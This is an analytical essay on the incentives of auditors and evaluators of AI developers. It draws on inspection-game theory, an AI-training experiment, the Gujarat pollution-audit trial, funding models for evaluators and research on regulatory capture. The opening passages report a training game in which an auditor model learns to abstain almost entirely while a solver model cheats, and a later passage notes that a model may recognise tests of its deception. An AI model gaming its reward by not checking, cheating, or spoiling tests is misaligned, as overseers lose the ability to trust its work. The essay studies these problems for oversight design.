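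Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver had improved, so the auditor gained too little from continuing to inspect. The theory predicts this, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong at the end of the run. The reward table also made abstaining safe. The auditor lost nothing for abstaining on a faulty program but lost 2 points for writing an unusable test, twice what it earned for catching a fault.

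It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. The controller used each of the eight profiles between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were almost the same. None of the baselines rotated the profiles at random, so variety alone might have produced the gain. Each method had only one full training run, so the gain could also be due to chance. Programming is an unusually favourable setting, because running the code shows whether an answer is right.

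### Paying auditors when nothing is wrong

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market of 50 AI companies and 50 auditors, in which the companies race to bring out a new technology. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win, but it risks a disaster. In what the paper calls the dilemma zone, society would be better off if companies took the time to be safe, but competition leads them to cut corners.

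Each auditor decides whether to invest in good methods. A high-quality auditor catches 60% of unsafe companies but loses 1 unit without government support, while a low-quality auditor catches none and breaks even. The government cannot tell the two apart directly, but companies know which kind of auditor they have before they decide how to behave. Auditors and companies then tend to copy whichever of their peers earn more.

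Under what the paper calls adversarial incentives, the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. These bounties end up discouraging good auditing, although they seem efficient because only auditors who find something are paid. A company that sees a good auditor behaves safely, so the auditor earns no bounty to cover what it invested. Companies with poor auditors behave unsafely and aren't caught. Over time auditors stop investing, and the market ends up about as unsafe as it would be without them, even if the government raises the bounty.

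Under vigilant incentives, every auditor is paid but loses the money if the government discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour. Suppose the payment is 1.2 units and companies act safely only when they face a good auditor. A good auditor keeps the payment and ends up 0.2 units ahead, while a poor one loses it and ends up with nothing. At this level of payment, most auditors in the dilemma zone invest, and companies behave more safely. Some auditors still grow complacent once the market is safe, so the problem never fully disappears. The arrangement collapses if a fifth of the money is spent on bounties instead.

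This seems to contradict the solver-auditor game, in which a larger reward for catching cheating raised compliance from 50% to 78%. The models differ in what the audited party knows. The solver cannot tell whether the auditor will check a given answer, so some cheating always remains for the auditor to find. The companies in Bova et al. know how good their auditor is and adjust to it completely. A bounty can therefore work when checks are a surprise, but it fails when the company knows in advance how hard the auditor will look. AI developers often do know this at present, because they negotiate with outside evaluators over what to show them and for how long.

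Vigilant incentives depend on someone finding what the auditor missed. Bova et al. accept that the government would need the expertise to monitor advanced AI for itself. Agarwal et al. propose a similar safeguard for AI training. A separate judge reviews a random share of the answers the auditor let through, and the auditor loses reward for any problems it missed.

In the earlier example, suppose a judge reviews 10% of unaudited answers and imposes a penalty of 100 on the auditor for each missed cheat it finds. Ignoring a cheat then carries an average penalty of 10, and equilibrium compliance rises from 50% to 69%. If the judge reviewed more than 20% of the answers, the solver would comply even if the auditor never looked, because a one-in-five chance of losing 5 cancels a gain of 1. Becker's model applies to an overseer that can commit to a fixed rate of checks, since the chance of detection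 does not fall when people start to behave. But it is hard to keep funding those checks year after year when they find almost nothing.

Bova et al. also apply their argument to reputation. If clients and regulators rate auditors by how many violations they expose, the ratings act as a bounty even though they involve no money. An auditor whose clients all behave well would look unproductive and might exaggerate small faults to keep its standing. Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, are different because the company offers the reward itself and usually faces no punishment for the flaw. Bova et al. think this would change if regulators began to penalise companies based on those reports.

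Vigilant incentives work less well in the model with 10 AI companies than with 50, which is a weakness because only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. The model also leaves out collusion between auditors and companies. It treats slowing low-risk technology as a harm, so its case for private auditors over a government regulator depends on how dangerous the technology is. A regulator that detects unsafe behaviour at the same rate eliminates it from the dilemma zone, but also holds companies back where the risks are small.

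### From trained models to companies

A company's managers can read a law and change their plans before anyone enforces it. A model in training changes only in response to rewards it has already received, so a penalty that never occurs in training has no effect on it. Companies are therefore easier to deter, since a credible threat can work without constant use. But they can also look for ways around a new rule before it takes effect, which Agarwal's solver could not do.

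Adaptive rewards transfer less easily to institutions. The controller could change the rules 80 times in a day's computing and measure the effect of each change on hundreds of problems. A legislature might revise auditors' pay once in several years, with only a few companies to learn from and no agreed measure of success. More encouragingly for slow institutions, the models did better with 40 long rounds than with 160 short ones, probably because they needed time to adapt before anyone could judge a change. However, this comparison used only one run of each schedule.

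The catch reward is also harder to set for a company audit. In the programming experiment, a catch was a bug that the tests confirmed within seconds. When an auditor reports that a developer's safeguards are weak, nobody may know for years whether the auditor was right, and the absence of a disaster proves little. So a regulator that pays for reported faults will be paying partly for alarming reports. One that takes money back for missed faults may punish careful auditors who were unlucky. Bova et al. warn that there may be no auditors at all if good ones face a serious risk of large penalties.

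An auditor whose income comes mainly from what it finds seems likely to lose its incentive to look as behaviour improves, whether it is a person or a neural network. This effect appears in the economics of private enforcement, in the model of the audit market and, with the reservations above, in the run with fixed default rewards. Professional pride may keep human auditors looking for longer than the models predict, as the laboratory experiments found that people do not follow the equilibrium closely. But a regulator that relies on bounties should expect scrutiny to weaken after a few years in which auditors find little, when new and unfamiliar risks may be appearing.

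All of these models also assume that whoever pays the auditor wants to know about violations. A developer that hires its own auditor may prefer a clean report, and the auditor may lose the next contract if it finds a serious fault. If that loss makes catching a violation worth less to the auditor than the audit costs, the solver-auditor game has a stable outcome after all, in which the auditor does not look and the company cheats.

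## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

People who distrust company-paid audits usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The company chooses its auditor and pays the fee.
2. The auditor wants the company to hire it again.
3. A critical report makes that less likely.
4. People who rely on the report cannot tell a careful audit from a careless one.
5. So, over time, reports become more lenient than the evidence justifies.

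An auditor can be lenient without taking a bribe. They can ask a narrower question or accept an explanation without checking it, and may sincerely believe the resulting report.

AI companies usually choose their evaluators even when they do not pay them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* mentions experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, which is why evaluators told the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they have to be careful. The argument therefore still holds when access replaces money, as long as the evaluator wants something that the company can withdraw.

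Whether auditors write lenient reports depends on what leniency costs them. Suppose an audit firm makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, it costs the firm $2 million on average. If a false clean report has a 5% chance of exposure, exposure has to cost the firm more than $40 million for honesty to be more profitable. Defenders of company-paid auditing usually argue that reputation, legal liability and professional norms make the cost high enough.

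### Reputation, liability and norms

Losing its reputation can destroy an auditor, but that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the misleading accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Scholl recalls in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Andersen's clients then abandoned it. Prosecutors had also charged the firm over the destruction of Enron documents, so the damage to its reputation may not have been the only cause. The threat may be weaker for the firms that remain. According to Scholl, governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they worry about having too few. A government that relied on two or three capable AI auditors would have the same reason to keep them in business.

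The agencies that rated loans before the 2008 financial crisis had much less to fear. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to grade each bundle. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. Scholl argues that the agencies acted sensibly given their incentives. Any penalty was about a decade away and never large enough to threaten their survival. An agency that refused to join in would have lost market share immediately.

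Andersen and the rating agencies both failed as checkers, although only Andersen collapsed afterwards and the agencies lost little. The threat of a severe penalty does not guarantee careful work, perhaps because the people doing the work do not expect a scandal. The rating agencies also risked losing business if they became known for strictness, because banks chose the agency even though investors relied on the grades.

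Reputation should work better when customers insist on a strict auditor. Scholl points out that people who buy a building want strong fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. Some buyers of AI might care less about strict audits, since part of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. They might even take a minimal audit as a sign that the developer concentrates on features.

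Liability does not depend on what customers can see, because a court or regulator can investigate after something goes wrong. But the penalty has to be large enough to deter the auditor. The accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. In the example above, an auditor certain to receive that fine would still do better by keeping the client happy. An AI auditor's liability would also be hard to establish while nobody agrees on what a competent evaluator should have found.

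The effect of professional norms is harder to isolate. A field experiment with factory auditors in India provides some evidence about it, and much better evidence about what happens when the audited company no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes work with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. A scheme dating from a 1996 court order required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an outside firm for a yearly audit. Auditors were supposed to visit each plant three times a year and measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney smoke.

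The scheme already had most of the safeguards that people propose for auditors. Audit teams needed scientific or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and could close a plant that broke the rules.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $210 to $320), although a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably never took the measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business to concentrate on consulting, because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. Professional standards may have kept these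 auditors honest, but the plants could hire someone else.

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 into a new audit scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the existing one. The new scheme differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors. In the first year, each received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $960) per plant, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
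- Independent experts, mostly from engineering colleges and similar institutions, repeated the measurements from a random 20% of visits, typically within a week. The auditors knew that these back-checks might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the least accurate third 35,000.

The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just below the legal limit. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of that limit.

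| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 73% | 19% |
| New scheme | 39% | 14% |

The excess of readings in this convenient range fell from 54 percentage points to 25. Auditors in the new scheme were much more truthful, but still not fully accurate. Duflo and colleagues found a similar improvement for all the pollutants they studied.

Plants in the new scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, averaged about 300 milligrams per litre in the existing scheme and 150 in the new one. Airborne particles averaged more than 250 parts per million in the existing scheme and less than 200 in the new one, though the legal limit was 150. The researchers put the extra cost at roughly $400 per plant per year for proper audits and $180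 for back-checks. They estimated the benefit at $7,275 per plant, but considered this figure so uncertain that they could not rule out that society gained nothing overall.

Honest reports can reduce pollution only if plants expect someone to act on them. Gujarat's regulator sometimes imposed heavy penalties, including closure, but its enforcement was far from complete. Between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, and many of them went unpunished.

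In a second part of the study, government teams made extra visits to a random half of the plants, which raised their average from 1.4 inspections a year to 3.1. Those plants received more than twice as many citations for violations but had no significant reduction in pollution. The estimated effect of the extra inspections on pollution was about half that of the audit reform, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the reform worked better.

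### Which change made the difference

Every plant in the new audit scheme received all of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which ones mattered. Auditors may have become more accurate because random assignment and central payment meant that a plant could no longer dismiss them for bad news. They may also have feared the back-checks, or been able to afford to take the samples, since the fee was nearly double the 24,000 rupees that plants in the existing scheme reported paying on average. Accuracy pay began only in the second year, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect, because by then the auditors also had a year's experience of back-checks.

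They combined these measures because an auditor who does not depend on the plant for work gains less from lying, so a smaller reward for accuracy can keep the auditor honest. The combination also fits the inspection games, in which an auditor with nothing to gain from silence may still have no reason to look. Random assignment and a flat fee remove the reason to lie, but auditors also need a reason to take the measurement, which back-checks and accuracy pay provide. The older safeguards of certification, limits on how long an auditor could stay with a plant and the threat of decertification applied to all the plants, and they did not prevent widespread false reporting in the existing scheme.

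The Gujarat remedy is harder to copy in AI auditing. A second team can sample the same chimney within a week and use the same measure. No comparable instrument exists for testing whether a model would deceive its developer, and a model that recognises a test may spoil the second measurement as well as the first. Gujarat also had enough willing auditors to fill the new scheme in both years. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a strong system of AI auditing. If only three evaluators can examine a developer's cybersecurity, choosing among them at random offers little protection, and choosing from a wider pool could give the job to a biology specialist.

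Duflo and colleagues expected the reform to matter less for Gujarat's largest plants. Engineering colleges and similar institutions, most of them nonprofit, audit those plants and may care more about their reputations than about winning business. The researchers had no data on the accuracy of these audits. If they are right, today's AI evaluators, several of which are nonprofits, may misreport less than the small private firms in the study did. The study's findings may apply better to the commercial evaluators that could replace them.

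### Who pays AI evaluators now

Under the largest announced plan, the developer pays its evaluator for the time being. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that a team led by Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, but Anthropic's announcement said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Each company may also work with others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. In October the arrangement was still at an early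 stage.

Accenture has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than the evaluation fee. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic became one of Accenture's select strategic partners, with a dedicated business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. The companies also agreed to invest together in a centre for designing products based on Claude. But Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, some of whom would want to know if Claude were unsafe. A small evaluator that depended on Anthropic for most of its income might find it harder to deliver bad news.

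On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under these conditions, evaluators could not be owned by a leading AI company or receive pay that depends on their findings, and they "should not have other significant commercial business" with such companies. Accenture does not appear to meet that last condition. The arrangement also seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic has set for evaluators of its most advanced models, including economic and operational independence from the company they evaluate.

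METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do on their own, comes closer to this. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. When Anthropic began discussing embedded evaluation with METR, the plan was for METR to use its own funds. Six METR staff now work inside Anthropic.

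METR therefore has no fee to lose, but Anthropic still chose it and could presumably decline to renew its access. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that others have attacked evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long supported work on AI risk. Such ties do not show that any finding is wrong, but because of them, refusing company money will not by itself persuade everyone that an evaluator is independent.

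An evaluator could also raise venture capital to avoid relying on a developer for its first few years. But its investors would expect sales to grow, and developers are the obvious customers for tests of their own models, so venture capital would probably only delay the conflict of interest.

### Other ways to pay

The arrangement closest to the Gujarat scheme is a levy on developers, with a separate body that assigns the auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators. Her organisation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund them. Gujarat tested central payment but not a levy, because the study funded the pool. Duflo and colleagues thought a levy would be easy to add there,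 since the regulator already charged plants for its own sampling. In AI, a few developers would supply most of the money, so they would have a strong incentive to seek influence over the body that spends it, especially if the pool were voluntary and they could threaten to leave.

A state can pay for evaluators out of taxes, but then they depend on politicians. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, senior officials fired the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, within days of hiring him. CAISI's remaining staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of a period when the government was deciding which new models the public could use.

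Insurers have a more direct interest in an accurate assessment, because an insurer that underestimates a danger pays for the mistake in claims. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer could examine the developer or hire someone else to do so, and would want to know about any problems before setting the premium.

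But insurers can charge for risk only if they can see it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often do not know which models their customers use or whether customers have the safety controls they describe. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify such controls. Another article from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for an AI insurance start-up, asks whether insurers will reduce harm or just shield their customers from liability. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse.

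| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | The auditor can lose the client by reporting a fault |
| A levy on developers | The body that runs the pool | Few auditors to assign, and a few large payers with reason to influence the pool |
| The state | A public agency | Politicians can dismiss the staff or stop the work |
| Philanthropic donors | Donors choose whom to fund, but the company chooses whom to admit | Doubts about the donors' views and connections, and no guarantee of continued support |
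| Insurers | The insurer | Poor information about the risk, and losses limited to the insurer's own capital |

A levy with assignment addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because the company no longer chooses or directly pays its auditor. It is also the only arrangement in the table that has been tested in something like a randomised trial, though the trial was in a very different industry and tested several changes together. Donor money is more useful as a temporary measure. It already pays for evaluators who can refuse a developer's fee, but donors cannot require a developer to admit them.

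### Freedman and Scholl on a market for auditors

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to check AI systems. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, he and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wrote that people knew of the incidents only because the companies had disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have found out otherwise (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026).

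In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman argues against relying on a government agency to do the auditing. The US Supreme Court had just ruled that the president can remove the heads of independent federal agencies at will. Freedman thinks their independence was always partly an illusion, since officials who defied a president risked their careers even when the law protected their jobs. He proposes separating the technical work of measuring what a system can do, which should be as far from politics as possible, from the political decision about what to do with the results, which belongs to elected governments. People tend to combine the two under the name of AI governance.

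In his design, CAISI would set measurement standards, and competing IVOs would test AI systems against risk thresholds set by Congress or through federal rules. The IVOs best at finding dangers and affordable ways to reduce them would keep the work whoever was president. An IVO that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Freedman sees competition as the way to make the science of testing advance as fast as AI systems, which a single agency with a fixed budget might struggle to do. Over time, the IVOs would build a shared account of the facts that no administration could easily distort. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that developers would have a reason to choose verification, since it would give them a trusted signal and more legal clarity.

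Scholl doubts that anyone can keep the facts out of politics. He points out that vaccines have come under political attack despite the evidence that they are safe. His main objection is that if developers can choose among IVOs, an IVO will attract clients by applying the least demanding rules the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as it can. Credit rating agencies were also certified by the government, and competition made their ratings worse. Under Fathom's proposal, the only serious penalty an IVO can impose is to end its relationship with a developer, which would also end its income from that client. An earlier version of the idea, by Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, allowed lesser penalties.

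Scholl then considers assigning auditors at random, a remedy proposed for the rating agencies. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO, but he thinks it would also destroy the competition that Freedman relies on for better methods. If he is right, a market for auditors cannot provide both independence and innovation.

Freedman expects IVOs to compete for the government's approval, whereas Scholl expects them to compete for developers' business. An IVO would care about both, and would favour whichever it could lose sooner. The evidence from Gujarat supports Scholl. Auditors there could lose their certification, but the regulator treated its review of their reports as mostly a formality, and competition pushed the price of a report below the cost of an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2012 model of credit ratings by Bolton and colleagues, in which more competition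 reduces the quality of the information.

The same experiment weakens Scholl's claim about random assignment. In its second year, auditors who had no say over which plants they audited still competed, because the most accurate third earned 50% more than the least accurate. A regulator could reward IVOs similarly, with higher fees or more assignments for those that find real faults or develop better tests. Paying for accuracy was possible in Gujarat because a back-check could establish within days which auditor was right.

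Freedman's case against relying on a government agency also survives much of Scholl's criticism. If politics can distort the findings of private testers, it can distort those of public ones at least as easily, and Scholl's essay does not propose another body to do the testing. But Freedman's own design gives a central role to CAISI, whose leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. An administration that disliked an IVO's findings could pressure its accreditors, and one that wanted to help a developer could leave a lenient IVO alone. The threat of losing accreditation will deter an IVO only if someone can recognise lenient work before an accident exposes it and is independent enough to act.

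## Overseers with objectives of their own

A levy or a government grant would free an auditor from relying on the developer's fee, but the auditor might still hope to examine the developer's next model, and its staff might hope to work there. In the 1980s the economist Jean Tirole worked out what it takes to keep a supervisor honest when the party it supervises can do it favours. The new funders also have aims of their own, since governments want their own country's companies to succeed and donors want progress on the cause they support.

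### Tirole's three-tier model

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, journal article 1986), Tirole placed a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The agent does the work, the supervisor partly observes how the agent does it, and the principal relies on the supervisor's report. In one of his examples, a bank sends an auditor to examine a firm. In AI, the principal might be a regulator, the supervisor an evaluator and the agent a developer.

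Tirole illustrates the problem with a workshop. A worker makes parts, an engineer inspects a sample for faults, and the owner sees only that the parts arrive. If the engineer and the worker have no private dealings, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can safely cut the worker's pay for each reported fault. But if the worker can do the engineer favours that the owner cannot see, the two can share the money the worker saves whenever the engineer hides a fault. In this example the reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to employ an engineer.

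The result is so bleak because favours pass between the two at no loss and the engineer can forge the sample. Economists often assume instead that the supervisor holds hard evidence, which it can hide but cannot invent, and that a favour loses some of its value on the way. The principal can then buy honesty, as long as:

gain from reporting > k × value of concealment

Here k is the benefit the supervisor gets from each unit the agent spends on favours. Suppose concealing a dangerous result is worth 100 to a developer, and k is 0.5 for the evaluator. The developer would spend up to 100 on favours, which would be worth up to 50 to the evaluator. Reporting must therefore leave the evaluator more than 50 better off than silence, through a reward for reporting or a penalty for silence.

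Suppose a finding would delay an AI launch at a cost of $500 million. The developer could gain by spending up to that much on favours to the evaluator to suppress it. Even if the evaluator received only 5% of the favours' value, reporting the finding would have to be worth more than $25 million to the evaluator, about a third of what METR raised in the six months to August 2026.

The principal can also try to make concealment less valuable. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, applied this kind of model to regulators and concluded that the response should be to reduce what interest groups have at stake. If a bad finding led to extra safeguards instead of a cancelled launch, hiding it might be worth 20 to the developer, and the evaluator would need only a little over 10. But a milder consequence also gives the developer less reason to make the model safe.

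Making favours harder to pass lowers k. According to *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, the cost of passing them depends on the amount at stake, the accuracy of the supervision and how much the supervisor dislikes risk, so "half their value" is not a constant.

A developer can also reward an evaluator for not looking. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up. Testing an advanced model takes skilled people weeks, so that condition probably doesn't hold for AI. The developer and evaluator might agree to leave an unreleased model out of the tests. A reward for reporting helps less here, because an evaluator that hasn't looked doesn't know whether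 it has given up a reward.

### Favours other than fees

Tirole thought most hidden rewards would not involve money. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers when managers wanted information. Crozier thought that common sense, and even the general interest, often led supervisors to falsify reports to make their group's results acceptable, so people can collude in this way without feeling corrupt.

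Some favours are worth more to an evaluator than they cost the developer, so k can be greater than 1. Letting an evaluator study an unreleased model may take a few days of a developer's staff time, but nobody else can offer that access. Developers can also give compute credits, which let the recipient use computing power or models without paying. METR has said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave it credits to support its research. Credits are valuable to evaluators that run expensive tests, even those that refuse developers' money.

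A developer can also offer its evaluators jobs. An account of the economist George Stigler's theory of regulation in ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, lists employment after politics among the rewards that industries use. People call the movement of staff between regulators and industry the revolving door. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) reports that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists from 2009 to the middle of 2010. The prospect of a job might make an AI tester more lenient, but it could also make the tester stricter, since finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a future employer. A compulsory waiting period before taking such a job would weaken the temptation but make evaluators even harder to recruit.

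Prestige may also sway an evaluator. In one experiment that Kwak describes, researchers labelled some people "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but actually more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Leading AI developers pay well and employ many of the field's best-known researchers, so an evaluator may take their objections more seriously than the same objections from an obscure company.

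### Capture by money, information and culture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. George Stigler gave the best-known economic account of it in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He thought industries with political power usually prefer protection from new competitors to cash subsidies, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

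He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where railways carried freight over long distances, which trucks could not yet do well. They were tighter where trucks threatened the railways' business.

So a captured regulator can still impose demanding rules. Large AI developers might welcome an audit requirement that is too expensive for smaller rivals, and outsiders would probably take it for a strict rule.

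Companies can also influence a regulator by shaping what it knows. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, observes that financial firms know more than their regulators, so the regulators have to deal with the firms constantly. It is hard to say objectively whether those dealings are essential or corrupting. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who describes interest groups flooding agencies with complex material that the agencies are legally required to consider. An AI evaluator that learns about a model mainly from the developer's documents may reach the developer's conclusions even if it has no wish to please the developer.

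Kwak writes about cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's view of the world. He argues that people are more easily persuaded by those they see as members of their own group, those of higher status and those they know socially. In one study he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though they were assigned to platoons at random.

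In 2010, he reports, staff setting up a new American agency to protect borrowers visited a large bank, where the bank's regulator kept a team of examiners on site. An employee of the regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive introduced himself, thinking the employee was one of the visitors.

Embedded evaluators at AI companies will work closely with the people they assess. Tirole's model supports rotating them, because long relationships make it easier for a supervisor and an agent to trade favours. He thought this helped explain why organisations use consultants and why some civil servants change posts regularly. But an evaluator may need months to learn how a developer's systems work, and rotation wastes much of that knowledge. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors did not stop false reporting.

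### Asking for proof

Capture is easier to allege than to prove. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the commission regulating railways. He expected the commission to take the railways' view more and more as it grew older. Writers on capture have quoted his letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission did.

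They ask anyone who alleges capture to state what the public interest was, in a form others could disprove. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases, but think false accusations are currently much more common.

Stigler's theory does not meet this standard. ProMarket calls his evidence crude and objects to his claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". Within about a decade of his article, the United States had abolished much of its regulation of airlines and trucking, which is hard to explain if powerful companies wanted to keep it. The theory of cultural capture may never meet the standard either. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes this, because any regulatory decision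 has more causes than are needed to explain it.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new agency. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but do not eliminate them. Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be common, which for AI is an argument for limiting developers' influence over their overseers without giving up on oversight. A legislature can ban gifts or require a waiting period for job moves between developers and overseers as a precaution, without proof of capture, much as courts bar judges from hearing their relatives' cases.

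### State institutes

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The renamed institute was to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. The government therefore wants both accurate warnings about Anthropic's models and the company's help with public services.

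In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the American institute into CAISI and made it the industry's main contact in government for testing. It also told CAISI to guard against foreign regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI had tested American models too, which makes the finding more credible. But a body with this mandate has less reason to publicise the weaknesses of an American model.

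These changes alone do not amount to capture. Elected governments may decide that cyberattacks matter more than bias, or that their country should lead in AI. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to judge capture is to compare policy with what a statute was intended to do. But in 2025 neither institute had its own statute setting out its purpose, so a minister could redirect either one without asking the legislature.

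A new mandate can also leave a risk unexamined, even if no one hides a finding. If an institute stops testing for bias, it will have no results on bias to report, so readers should not conclude from the lack of any mention of discrimination that the model treats people fairly.

### Regulators

Regulators can have their own financial interests. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks before the 2008 crisis, collected fees from the institutions it supervised. According to Kwak, it apparently tried to attract more of them with the promise of lax regulation. Scholl fears that private verification bodies would compete for clients in this way, and the example suggests that a public agency can too if companies can choose their regulator.

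Agencies that license auditors face pressure from the auditors as well as the developers. Stigler expected every occupation with enough political power to try to control entry. If he is right, the first AI auditors to register in California will have reason to ask for strict qualifications. Some of those requirements would protect the public from incompetent auditors, while others would mostly shield established firms from competition. The two kinds are hard to tell apart while the field is short of staff and agreed methods.

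### METR and other non-profit evaluators

METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The team tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and some people took this for auditing. METR became a separate organisation in December 2023. Its *Updates* record new funding in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from philanthropists.

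METR corrected the impression that it had audited the two models, which an organisation that mainly wanted prestige could have let stand. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. A confidentiality agreement covered all of it, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a decision to release a model. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never tested the final version.

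Like any evaluator that relies on developers for access, METR has a reason to avoid offending them. As a charity that studies serious risks, it also has a reason to find them. Donors give because they think the danger is real, and several years of reassuring results could make the work look less urgent. Staff who joined because they worry about AI may also scrutinise a reassuring result more closely than an alarming one. There is no reason to expect these opposing pressures to cancel out, since an evaluator could be too lenient with a company that grants it access and too harsh on one that does not.

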